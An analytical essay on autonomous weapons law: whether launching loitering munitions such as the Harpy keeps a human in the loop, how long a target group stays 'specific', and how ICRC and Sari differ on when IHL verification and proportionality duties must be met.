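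This account explains why the argument about who selects has been so hard to settle, but the exclusion sentence is still useful. Under that sentence, whether a weapon is excluded depends on how far people had narrowed the candidates before the weapon took over. It is excluded if they had narrowed them to particular objects or a particular formation, and covered if they had stopped at a class. Sari also thinks that some divisions of labour between people and weapons are clear cases, since he treats a weapon sent against a preselected target as doing no target selection.

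His distinction is less convincing for mines. He excludes them from target selection because they typically apply no discriminating criteria and react to whatever sets them off. But CAPTOR was designed to detect submarines by sound and ignore surface ships, which looks much like matching an object to a profile. If the Harpy selects radars, CAPTOR seems to have selected submarines. The better reason for treating most mines separately may be that a different part of the CCW already regulates them.

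Sari also doubts that the adopted text settled as much as the consensus suggests. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, he calls the formula a mixed success that leaves key questions unresolved. Earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which he takes to mean parts that a weapon needs to work. The adopted wording, "operating together", could cover a much looser network. A drone might spot a tank, a computer elsewhere might confirm the match, and any of several launchers might fire. The parts used could change from one attack to the next, so it would not always be possible to say in advance which combination was the weapon system, let alone which part of it selected the tank. He expects these questions to return in any negotiations.

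### When the column breaks up

A group that is specific when a scout reports it may not be two hours later. Suppose that the twelve tanks scatter along side roads after the scout's report, and that three tanks from another unit drive into the search area. A munition programmed to recognise a tank's profile can't tell the twelve from the three. If it is equally likely to meet any of the fifteen first, there is a 20% chance that it attacks a tank the crew never saw. If the column has spread out across a province that contains 100 other armoured vehicles with the same profile, the chance is about 89%, even though the crew's orders still name the column as the target.

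Mixing with other vehicles weakens the claim that the crew selected the target more than dispersal alone does. If the twelve tanks spread out over empty desert, and the crew knows that no others are nearby, any tank the munition finds will be one of the twelve. Mixing weakens the claim most when the newcomers look like members of the group. Buses that join a column of tanks may not fit the profile. But if the group is twelve supply lorries and they turn on to a motorway, the munition cannot distinguish them from civilian lorries of the same model, even though the crew identified every one an hour earlier.

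A group can stay specific if the weapon reaches it quickly or someone keeps track of its members. BONUS shells usually arrive within a minute or two, by which time a column moving at 30 kilometres an hour has gone at most a kilometre. A drone could also keep its camera on the column and send the tanks' positions to the munition throughout the flight. A munition that flies for two hours on one old report meets neither condition.

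Brazil raised this problem on 31 August. It accepted that the exclusion sentence should exclude ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, which fly for a short time. But it argued that a loitering munition could also be directed at a specific target and then search for it for hours or even days while the situation changed. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland supported Brazil that afternoon, saying that the operator's assessment degrades as a system operates over more space and time.

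In den Bosch put a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", on the screen. Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text, provided that people had to determine both the target and the moment. Türkiye opposed it because requiring both would make the exclusion harder to satisfy, and loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons that had qualified on the target condition alone would count as autonomous.

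Singapore raised the practical objection that nobody can fix the exact moment when a missile or torpedo will reach a moving target. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Bangladesh pointed out that if a crew could satisfy the condition by setting a broad period, the weapon would still determine when to strike within it. A requirement to determine the moment could therefore exclude almost no weapons or far too many, depending on how precise the moment had to be.

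The Chair's statement on 4 September covered who must determine a group, but not how long that determination lasts. A group is more naturally read as specific only while the people's identification still matches what the weapon will hit. That reading implies a time limit, which would be a couple of hours for tanks on an empty plain and perhaps a few minutes for lorries approaching a motorway. But a state could argue that a crew which identified a column at noon has determined a specific group, even if its munition is still searching at dusk.

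## Whether the launch decision keeps a human in the loop

A weapon can count as autonomous under the GGE's description while its supporters still maintain that a human decided to use force. The argument that the person who launches it is in the loop has three steps:

1. A human is in the loop if a human decides to use force.
2. Launching a weapon within set limits is a decision to use force.
3. After launch, the weapon only carries out that decision.

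Work's CNAS paper comes close to arguing that the launch decision keeps a human in the loop. Work holds that only people should decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill, and he counts activating an autonomous weapon as such a decision. He would let the weapon then finish the sequence without further oversight. But he doesn't call the launching crew "in the loop", a phrase he uses only for weapons that wait for a person before continuing.

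In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), two bodies that advise the Dutch government on foreign affairs and international law distinguished a narrow loop from a "wider loop". In the narrow loop, someone selects and attacks a specific target. The wider loop also includes setting objectives, choosing weapons, planning the attack and considering the consequences for civilians. They placed the Harpy's crew outside the narrow loop but inside the wider one. In their view, a person still makes the definitive decision to use force, but does so when deploying and activating the weapon rather than just before the strike.

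It is hard to see how people could ever leave the wider loop, because a machine would then have to do everything from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of its own deployment. The councils doubted that any state would want such a machine. A crew is in the wider loop whether the munition it launches can engage targets for five minutes or for a month, so the idea doesn't help determine how wide the engagement window may be.

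### A decision about one strike or about many possible strikes

The main objection to the first step is that the decision must concern the strike that actually happens. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* describes the organisation's call for human control over "individual attacks". That wording might allow the Harpy, since a crew could argue that one flight is one attack. Bode and Watts are stricter, because they want states to keep "real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions, and nobody who launches a Harpy in its autonomous mode assesses a specific radar.

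The usual reply is that armies have never met such a standard. The Dutch councils point out that people have fought without live knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to abort an attack in flight. Work adds that the CBU-105's 40 submunitions strike within seconds of release, so supervising them would take 40 operators. These are good replies to a demand for constant supervision but weaker ones to a demand that somebody choose the targets, because the crew that drops a CBU-105 does choose a target, the column.

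Is a decision about a set of possible strikes enough to keep a human in the loop? People make decisions like this in ordinary life. A woman who tells her bank to pay every electricity bill has decided to pay the March bill before she sees it. But if a faulty meter produces a bill for £40,000, it would be odd to say she had decided to pay that one. Her instruction covered it, but she assumed when she gave the instruction that the bills would be much alike.

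A decision to launch at a set of targets is enough to keep a human in the loop when the possible strikes don't differ in ways that would have changed the decision. If the crew would have given the same order after seeing any of the radars in the area, it has in a fair sense decided to attack each of them. But if one radar stands in a hospital car park and the crew would have held its fire had it known, the crew did not decide to attack that radar, even though its order covered it.

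Approval just before a strike isn't always better than approval at launch. The Dutch councils say that an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, has no meaningful control. A crew that has watched an area for a week before launching may know more about what it will hit than an operator with two seconds to confirm a target shown as a square on a screen. But the operator can see what has changed since the launch.

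### Artillery, mines and subordinates

Launching a Harpy is a conditional decision to use force, even though the munition attacks nothing if no radar switches on. A crew that orders the destruction of any radar that transmits before noon has committed itself to using force if one does, so the objection to the second step that launching only permits force fails. It is harder to say how much a person can leave open and still have decided on the result. Artillery, mines and orders to subordinates are useful comparisons because people already have firm views about them.

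A gun crew that fires at a position behind a hill has decided to use force, although it can't see the target or recall the shell. Poor accuracy doesn't change this. American bomber crews in the Second World War decided to bomb their targets in Germany, even though, according to Work, half of their bombs fell more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) away.

The comparison with artillery fails because the crew launching a search munition sets only the limits of where and when it can strike. A gun crew chooses where and roughly when the shell will land, and can ask someone to look at the place just beforehand. LOCAAS, the cancelled American munition, could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and attack a match anywhere inside. That is about 50 times the area within 3,300 feet of a bomb's aim point, which is about three square kilometres. A bomb that landed a kilometre from its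 aim point had missed, but a search munition that strikes at the far edge of its area has worked as its crew intended.

Search munitions are also more selective than artillery in one respect, because they ignore whatever doesn't fit their target profile, while a shell will hit a school bus as readily as a tank. As artillery use shows, a person can decide on a strike without seeing the target, but the comparison is little help with weapons whose users haven't chosen where to strike.

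Mines are a closer comparison. A soldier who lays one doesn't know which vehicle will set it off or when, and if laying it is a decision to use force, so is launching a Harpy. Yet Scharre and Horowitz describe humans as out of the loop once someone has activated a mine. Both descriptions seem right. If a mine kills a farmer ten years after a war, somebody decided to use force, but few people would say a human was in the loop when the farmer died. The comparison supports the second step of the argument but weakens the first, because it shows that a decision to use force can remain in effect after all control over the result has ended.

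A mine stays where someone put it, so an army can map it, mark it and warn people away. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack by the CAPTOR naval mine extremely low because there were no civilian objects at the depths where it operated and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. If he is right, CAPTOR was safe even though its users chose neither the submarine it attacked nor the day of the attack. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that a human controls each strike.

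The closest comparison to an engagement window is an order to a subordinate. A commander might tell a patrol to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a valley before dark, which sets a class of target, an area and a time limit. Armies depend on such orders, and the commander has clearly decided to use force. But the patrol leader may notice that a radar stands beside a clinic, and can radio for advice or refuse to attack, so the patrol leader is the human in the loop for that strike. If the commander sends a munition instead, nobody makes that later judgment, even if the order is identical.

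A trained dog may be a better comparison than a soldier. Lipton (2023), in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms*, quotes Paul Scharre comparing a homing missile to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The officer picks the suspect, and the dog chases them. To match the Harpy, the officer would have to release the dog into a district to bite the first person who smelled of explosives. The officer would have decided to use force there without choosing the person bitten.

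### What the machine settles

The Dutch councils defend the third step by arguing that the weapon "does not make any decisions", because it follows human rules in response to signals from its sensors. CEPA, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the Harpy's behaviour is predictable because the munition can't learn or change the rules that a person set for it, though it could still cause collateral damage.

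Scharre, by contrast, defines such weapons as ones that "search for, decide to engage, and engage targets on their own", a definition quoted in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. The Dutch councils themselves write that the weapon "decides which specific target" to attack, shortly before denying that it makes decisions. The choice of verb matters little, because a device can determine an outcome without deliberating, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. The more important disagreement is about how much the human decision leaves to the weapon.

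Scharre treats the Harpy differently from a homing missile because its crew launches it without aiming at a particular radar, whereas the crew of a homing weapon chooses a target first. He and Horowitz give the example of the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The microphones couldn't tell the chosen ship from another. But sending the torpedo out to look for ships would have wasted it, so submarine crews found a ship, fired at it and let the torpedo correct their aim.

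A crew that launches a Harpy leaves open whether it will attack a radar and, if so, which one, where, and when. Suppose a crew launches one on Monday and another on Tuesday, with the same settings and information. Monday's munition destroys a radar on a bare hilltop at ten in the morning, and Tuesday's destroys one at the edge of a village at four in the afternoon. The crew made the same decision both times, so that decision can't explain why only the second strike endangered villagers. The difference arose from which radars the enemy operators switched on and which signals the seeker matched. If two Zaunkönig torpedoes had hit different ships, the usual reason would have been that their crews fired at different ships.

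CEPA is right that the Harpy is predictable in the sense that the crew knows what rule it will follow, but the crew can't predict whether it will strike in a village. The Dutch councils accept this uncertainty, since they ask only that a commander be able to foresee what might happen, not precisely what will. That is a sensible standard for accepting a risk, but a commander who accepts the risk of a strike has not chosen that strike.

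The best defense of the third step is that every order leaves something open. A pilot ordered to destroy a bridge still chooses the angle of approach. Some of what is left to a weapon is equally minor. The crew of a CBU-105 wants the whole column destroyed and has no reason to care which submunition hits which tank. But a crew does have reason to care whether a weapon attacks a radar beside a village. The weapon carries out the crew's decision only if the crew would have been indifferent to whatever is left to the weapon, which is the test that the electricity bill failed.

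Türkiye stated a related position at the GGE on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the report did not preclude autonomous functions "performed within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". She also said that the report's references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

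The delegate's statement gives the argument limited support. Her examples were navigation, which involves no attack, and self-protection, which may involve one. She did not mention searching for targets or say how wide the parameters could be. Her statement also gives only one government's understanding of the text. A government could agree that control need not be constant and still require it just before a strike.

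### Five levels of human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reject the wider loop as too permissive. They accept that decisions at the planning stage may be enough for targets that planners already know about and can map. They think such decisions help much less when a weapon attacks whatever it encounters, especially a loitering weapon, because the conditions that justified the launch may change during the flight. They also quote the ICRC's view that control in the wider loop doesn't adequately capture what IHL requires.

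Their alternative is a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles, is their own example. The other examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Amoroso and Tamburrini's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A Harop operator picks out a radar on video | The normal rule |
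| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | An operator marks one of three vehicles that the software has outlined | The normal rule |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The software outlines one vehicle and waits | An exception, for instance for targets already known |
| 4 | The weapon selects and attacks while a person watches and can stop it | Phalanx in automatic mode | An exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
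| 5 | The weapon selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | The Harpy in its autonomous mode | Incompatible with meaningful control |

The scale clearly sets out what people do after launch but leaves out how much they decided beforehand. A munition that searches one field for 30 seconds and one that searches a sea for a month are both at level 5. Read literally, level 5 may even include the BONUS shell, whose submunitions find tanks to attack with nobody able to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise other proposals for risking a ban on weapons whose lawfulness nobody had disputed, but their own proposal runs a similar risk. Their rules do depend on the place and the mission, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not accept level 5 however tightly area or time were limited.

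The Dutch councils adopted the five levels in their 2021 update and dropped the "loop" terms, which they had found unhelpful in international talks. But they kept the idea that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier people should exercise control over it. They described level 5 as the absence of human control, considered it incompatible with IHL, and urged the Netherlands to seek an explicit ban.

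Yet the councils also listed the Harpy as a semi-autonomous weapon, a category they wanted Dutch forces to have under regulation. They took this classification from a French military ethics committee, which asked whether a weapon could change its own programmed criteria or start using lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy can't rewrite its criteria, and it doesn't fly until someone launches it. The Netherlands could therefore consider buying it under the French test, even though its autonomous mode falls under the ban when classified by the five levels. The results differ largely because the launch counts as human intervention under the French test, while classification by the five levels depends on what people do after the launch.

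Horowitz also wants to drop the "loop" terms, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks they create imaginary barriers to autonomous weapons by implying continuous oversight that even ordinary missiles lack. He would prefer officials to talk about human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. That wording avoids implying that someone is watching a screen, but it leaves open how much a commander must know about a strike to have exercised judgment over it.

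### From one field to a whole sea

The table shows a series of imaginary launches in which the weapon needs no approval to attack. Only the first and last are meant to be easy cases.

| Search | What the launching crew can say beforehand about the object it will hit |
|---|---|
| One field for 30 seconds | The tank that a scout is watching now |
| A valley for 15 minutes | One of nine tanks that a scout counted an hour ago |
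| 100 km² of farmland for two hours | Probably a tank from a battalion reported there that morning |
| A province for nine hours | An armoured vehicle, perhaps one that has not arrived yet |
| A stretch of coast for a week | A warship of a certain type, if one comes |
| A whole sea for a month | Some ship that fits the profile, if the war is still going on |

The crew has in effect chosen the tank when it launches over the field, but little more than a kind of ship when it launches over the sea. There is no obvious point in between at which the crew stops controlling the strike. If the field search covers 0.1 square kilometres in 30 seconds and the sea search covers 400,000 square kilometres (slightly less than the Black Sea) in a month, about 2,700 steps separate them, each making either the area or the time 1% larger. It would be absurd to say that a crew controls a strike after a search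 of 30 seconds but not after one of 30.3 seconds. If no step removes control, the month-long search seems to be as well controlled as the 30-second one.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough of them leaves no heap, because losses too small to notice can add up to a large one. Philosophers disagree about exactly where the reasoning goes wrong, but hardly anyone concludes that a single grain is a heap.

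Counting halvings gives a rough measure of the crew's share in choosing the target. Suppose the enemy has 64 radars. Choosing one of them means halving the number of candidates six times, from 64 to 32 and so on. A crew that draws an area containing four radars has done four of the six halvings and left two to the seeker and the enemy. If the area contains 32, the crew has done one and left five. Expanding an area that already contains many radars to take in one more hardly changes the crew's share, but expanding an area from one radar to all 64 removes that share entirely. The measure is crude, because the crew seldom knows how many radars there are, and counting ignores differences between radars, such as one being beside a hospital.

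In a real operation, the steps are also uneven. If a ferry that resembles the target crosses the search area at 2:00 every afternoon, extending the search from 1:50 to 2:10 makes a large difference. Adding 20 minutes in the middle of the night may make almost none. A commander who knows the area can look for such jumps, but they come at different points in different places, so they don't give a general boundary.

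The most defensible answer is therefore that the launch decision keeps a human in the loop for a strike to the extent that it determines what the weapon hits, in the respects that would have mattered to the person deciding. This explains why firing a HARM at a known radar differs from sending a Harpy to look for one. It also distinguishes a BONUS shell from a month-long search, which the five levels do not.

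People on both sides already treat human control partly as a matter of degree. The Dutch councils wrote in 2015 that human control is greater when a weapon's tasks are limited, its surroundings change little, its mission is short and its movement is restricted. In their 2021 update, they accept far-reaching autonomy only if the duration and area are limited. American defence leaders, according to Work, kept LOCAAS out of service because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. Scharre wrote in Just Security that a later version under development included a human in the loop, much as the Harop did after the Harpy.

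An answer of degree is harder to use as a rule, because a soldier needs to know whether a launch is allowed and can't tell that from "partly in the loop." An army that wants a wider window can also argue each time that it is only slightly wider than the last one, so the 1% steps become a practical problem. Bode and Watts think something like this has already happened with automation in loitering munitions, which they say has set worrying precedents for human control. Requiring approval for every strike would resist that drift but would also forbid even the 30-second search. A fixed limit on area and time could also resist the drift. Such a limit would be partly arbitrary, like a voting age, which can be justified even though people mature gradually.

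### Responsibility without control

A person can be responsible for a strike without having controlled it. Defenders of autonomous weapons often answer doubts about control by pointing to someone who is responsible. In his interview with ChinaTalk, Horowitz says that a responsible human would still have to activate a drone swarm and would be accountable if something went wrong. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the person would control what the swarm did. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian didn't choose the victim and barely controlled the car, but people blame him because he set out knowing that he might lose control. A crew that launches into far too wide an area may deserve blame for the same reason, even if it didn't control the strike.

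The Dutch councils distinguish several kinds of responsibility, which require different amounts of control. International criminal law normally requires intent or awareness of the consequences, though the councils think knowingly accepting the risk of an attack on civilians may be enough. A commander could be guilty of recklessness if he activated a weapon whose effects he could not reasonably predict, but neither he nor the operator would be guilty if the weapon malfunctioned in an unforeseeable way. Under military law, the commander is still responsible for what happens on the battlefield, including a machine's unexpected behaviour, and may be disciplined without having committed a crime.

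States can be responsible with even less human control. The councils suggest a treaty that would make a state liable for damage from technical faults even if it had taken all reasonable care, as some space treaties already do. Nobody would need to show that a person had controlled, or could have foreseen, the particular strike.

An operator who watches a truck on video and approves an attack on it is in the loop by any definition. But she may not be to blame for a mistaken attack if she relied on careful intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

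Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve three purposes, and a launch decision serves some better than others. The first is to stop malfunctions from harming civilians. A cutoff time helps, but nobody can notice a mistake two hours into the flight and call the munition back. The second is to have a moral agent make the decisions that affect people's lives. The crew has decided that the operators of some radar may die, but not which radar. The third is to make someone answerable. The launch decision serves this purpose best, since a known person set the limits and gave the order.

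Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that commanders, programmers and manufacturers may each argue that their role was limited and that the weapon behaved unpredictably. The Dutch councils suggested in 2015 that autonomous weapons could record data and send it to a database for later investigation. A Harpy without a data link destroys any record on board when it strikes, so investigators would depend on the settings saved at the launcher and whatever the crew had written down about why they chose them.

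## Whether the legal duties of an attacker can be met at launch

People who launch a search munition have the same legal duties as any other attacker, whether or not the launch gives them control of the strike. Most of these duties depend on facts about the object under attack and its surroundings. A crew that has chosen only a class of target does not yet have those facts, so lawyers disagree about whether it can meet the duties at launch.

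### The duties and whom they bind

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives and that no other rule of the Protocol protects them. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

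The verification duty requires attackers to do what is feasible to check that a target is military, but not to guarantee the result. According to Sari, the governments that negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to ensure that their targets were military. Feasibility depends partly on military considerations, such as the risk to a reconnaissance team or a shortage of surveillance drones. A commander who takes every feasible step and still hits a civilian bus has not broken this particular duty.

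The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol. Israel makes the Harpy, and India and Türkiye have bought it. Russia and Ukraine are parties. Customary law, which develops from the general practice of states, also binds countries outside the treaty, and the ICRC identifies a customary rule matching each of these duties. The United States disputes parts of the ICRC's account of custom, but its military manual requires attackers to confirm that they are about to hit the intended target. Governments disagree more about when someone must perform these duties than about whether the duties exist.

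### The launch, the window or each strike

The Protocol counts any act of violence against the enemy as an attack, even one made in defence. A rifle shot clearly fits this definition. If a Harpy circles for six hours and then destroys a radar, the attack could have begun either when the Harpy left its canister or when it dived.

If the launch counts as the attack, the crew has to judge only what it can know at that moment, as a gun crew does when it fires a shell. The duty to cancel an attack then hardly applies after launch. This reading makes sense for a shell that lands within a minute, but much less sense for a munition that flies for hours.

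If the attack lasts for the whole engagement window, the duty to cancel it lasts as long as the flight. A crew that launches at noon and learns of a ceasefire at three must stop the munition if it can. But this reading might also let the crew weigh the expected deaths and military gain of all its strikes together. Suppose a crew launches four Harpys at four radars. Three radars stand on bare hills, and a strike on the fourth would kill eight people in the clinic beside it. Over the whole window, the crew weighs eight deaths against four radars. If each strike is a separate attack, the crew must weigh those deaths against the fourth radar alone, and a commander might well find them excessive.

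Adding up strikes in this way can also conflict with Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. If the four radars are in different parts of a town, a crew that makes one assessment for "the radars in the town" arguably does this, because it weighs civilian harm as if the town contained one target. The crew could reply with some force that the rule is about bombs that fall on everything between the objectives, whereas each Harpy dives at one radar, but that describes the weapon and not how the crew weighed the harm. The ICRC notes that the 1996 protocol on mines includes the same rule, so states have already extended it to weapons that wait for a target.

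Treating each strike as a separate attack avoids this problem, but if an attack starts only when the munition picks out a radar, the duties arise when nobody is there to perform them. Sari cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who finds that the narrowest reading of this kind essentially rules out autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's solution is to treat each strike as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It points out that several rules in the mines protocol apply from the moment someone lays a mine. It also argues that people must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation. This second argument depends on the premise that people must make the assessments, which Sari does not accept.

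Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, insist that an attacker may consider the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for loitering munitions sent against radars as part of a coordinated raid on an air-defence system, where each strike helps the raid succeed. But it says such an attack must be a finite event with defined limits. A standing order to destroy any radar that appears this month would probably not qualify.

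### The ICRC's case for judging every possible strike beforehand

The ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks, but holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Before activating the weapon, the crew must therefore make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it and wherever and whenever it occurs within the set limits. The crew must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes.

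In the example of the four radars, the crew could not justify the launch by weighing eight deaths against all four radars. The weapon might strike the radar beside the clinic, so if eight deaths would be excessive for that radar alone, the crew must exclude the clinic from the area or not launch. A larger area or longer period allows more possible strikes, and one foreseeable unlawful strike is enough to forbid the launch. The ICRC therefore derives narrow limits on area and time from duties that do not specify either.

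Proportionality is especially hard to judge in advance because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change. The harm depends on who is near the target at the time of the strike, and it includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power because the strike damaged a cable. The advantage of destroying a radar that covers the route of an air raid is much greater before the raid than after it.

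The ICRC also considers some launches indiscriminate whatever the weapon hits. One example is a launch against a type of troop carrier when the crew could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Another is a launch by a crew that does not know what else might match the target profile.

The ICRC does not say what percentage risk would satisfy this standard, so two armies could accept its principle and still set very different windows. In the farmland model, a munition searching for 15 minutes had about a 2% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A lawyer could call such a strike possible but not reasonably expected.

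The duty to cancel affects which weapon a commander may choose. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. A commander who has both a Harpy in its autonomous mode and a Harop, whose operator can call off a strike, might have to use the Harop. If nobody can monitor and stop a weapon, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disarm itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

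### Sari's case that verification continues until the strike

Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon will hit. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The rule refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and Sari finds the same focus on particular objects in its earlier drafts, military manuals and court judgments.

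One of these judgments concerned the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik in 1991. The trial judges did not accept the unsupported claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, because they found no credible intelligence about the specific target. In another case from the wars in Yugoslavia, appeal judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful based on the character of the zones where they took place. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, but both count against a crew that defends a strike by describing what the area generally contained.

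Sari divides verification into four elements. Someone or something must gather information about the possible target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one to which these findings apply. Sari calls this last element individuation. In a planned strike, the pilot or gunner does it just before firing. When a search munition is launched, there is no particular object to confirm yet.

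Sari applies these elements to two model systems, one based on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera and machine-learning software. A pilot normally assigns a target to each SPICE-250, but Sari imagines a more autonomous use in which the weapon searches an area for several classes of target, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns.

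| Element | Harpy model | SPICE-250 model |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of radar signals; the munition detects signals in the area | People supply the target profiles; the weapon searches the area and detects objects |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required level of certainty; the munition compares each signal with the library | People set the required level of certainty; the weapon classifies each object by learned features |
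| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile radars of these types are military objectives | People decide this before launch for every class |
| Individuation | The munition confirms that a particular transmitter matches, then dives | The weapon confirms a match, ranks the candidates and tracks the chosen one until it strikes |

The Harpy does only a modest share of the work because it recognises a radar by its hostile signal, the feature that defines the class. The hypothetical SPICE-250 relies on visual features that are only proxies for the legal category. If it could adjust its own profiles, it would also influence what counts as a lawful target, a decision assigned to people in the table.

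The row on legal characterisation has a weakness. The legal test includes the military advantage of destroying the object at the time. A crew can decide at noon that hostile radars generally meet this test, but it cannot decide that a particular radar will still meet it at six. By Sari's own argument, judging a class is not the same as judging an object. The Harpy does not judge the particular radar either, because it checks only the signal.

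The required level of certainty is also harder to set in advance than the table suggests. Sari reports that Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". In the farmland model, eight out of nine matches were tanks, which meets the Norwegian standard. If nine-tenths of the tanks leave, the same software with the same settings no longer meets it, because only 44% of matches are tanks. A crew therefore can't meet the standard by choosing a setting alone, and also needs to know roughly how many tanks and civilian vehicles are in the area.

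### The two answers side by side

| Question | ICRC | Sari |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what may make the legal assessments? | Only people | People or machines, provided that the result meets the standard the law sets for people |
| When is verification complete? | Before activation, for every possible strike | When the weapon has confirmed its particular target |
| When does proportionality fall to be judged? | Before activation, for every possible strike | After the weapon has selected its target |
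| What limits the window? | How well people can foresee every possible strike | What the weapon, or a person it contacts, can assess during the flight |

Sari thinks the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful if applied consistently, because it requires people to make the legal assessments, and nobody can verify an object before a person or machine has selected it. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

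Sari's objection is weaker where people can rule out everything except lawful targets. The crew that laid a CAPTOR mine had not identified any particular submarine. But if Work is right that the mine posed almost no risk to civilian or friendly vessels, the crew had good reason to think that any submarine that triggered it would be an enemy one. The crew had checked what could enter the area, and since the law requires only feasible verification, that may be enough. The objection is much stronger against a crew that sends a munition across a province full of roads, because that crew has no comparable knowledge of what the munition could encounter.

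Sari's own approach leaves open who judges proportionality after launch, and he describes three options. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack and requires a working link. It could make the judgement itself, but Sari notes near-universal agreement that current AI cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage in context. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This last option requires less advanced technology but makes the weapon much less useful. A munition that breaks off near civilian objects as well as people might find few targets in a town.

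Sari thinks that if a person could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, all else being equal, the duty requires that person's involvement. But he would let an army leave all four elements to a machine if the machine is capable enough and human checking would take so long that the military advantage would be lost. An army could exploit this exception by buying fast weapons without datalinks and then arguing that human checks were not feasible. The ICRC's rule about comparing the weapon with the available alternatives would help prevent that.

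### States that accept judgement in advance

The United States holds that existing law allows people to use their judgement before an autonomous weapon selects its target. Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, the rules on distinguishing targets and on proportionality bind people. The law does not require weapons to make legal determinations, even if they select and engage targets. The person who uses the weapon must take feasible precautions, which may include monitoring it or setting it to deactivate after a certain time.

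The American and ICRC positions are closer than they might appear from the negotiations. Both place the legal duties on people and expect them to think ahead. However, the ICRC wants the user to be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, and considers this realistic only under strict limits. The American manual treats a time limit as one precaution that may be appropriate in some circumstances. Under the American approach, a commander could therefore justify a long time window by showing that the precautions were reasonable for that attack.

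According to Sari, the Chair's summary of the GGE's first session in 2026 recorded broad recognition among governments that complying with the law does not necessarily require direct, continuous or real-time human control throughout. The June 2026 draft called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", but did not specify when this should happen. Sari points out that the phrase could mean either that only a person may make the assessment, or that a person must be responsible for it but a machine may do part of it.

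Marco Sassòli, a law professor whom Sari cites, makes the clearest legal case for advance judgement. He argues that the people who plan an attack may be far from it in time and place, as long as they define the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them. The second condition is demanding. For example, a Harpy has the information to apply a frequency setting, but not an instruction to avoid radars beside occupied buildings.

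Some countries' rules for ordinary strikes also make it harder to rely on an old assessment. The British manual requires constant review of target lists, because a building that houses an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective when the headquarters moves. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, verification continues after a target is put on an approved list. The intelligence must be current, and someone must keep reassessing the target until the attack. A whole class of objects would seem to need at least as much attention after approval as a single named building.

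### A search along the border between Alpha and Beta

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published 43 fictional scenarios to help governments work through these duties. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) presents them as a way to make abstract discussions more concrete. The scenarios come with questions but no legal conclusions.

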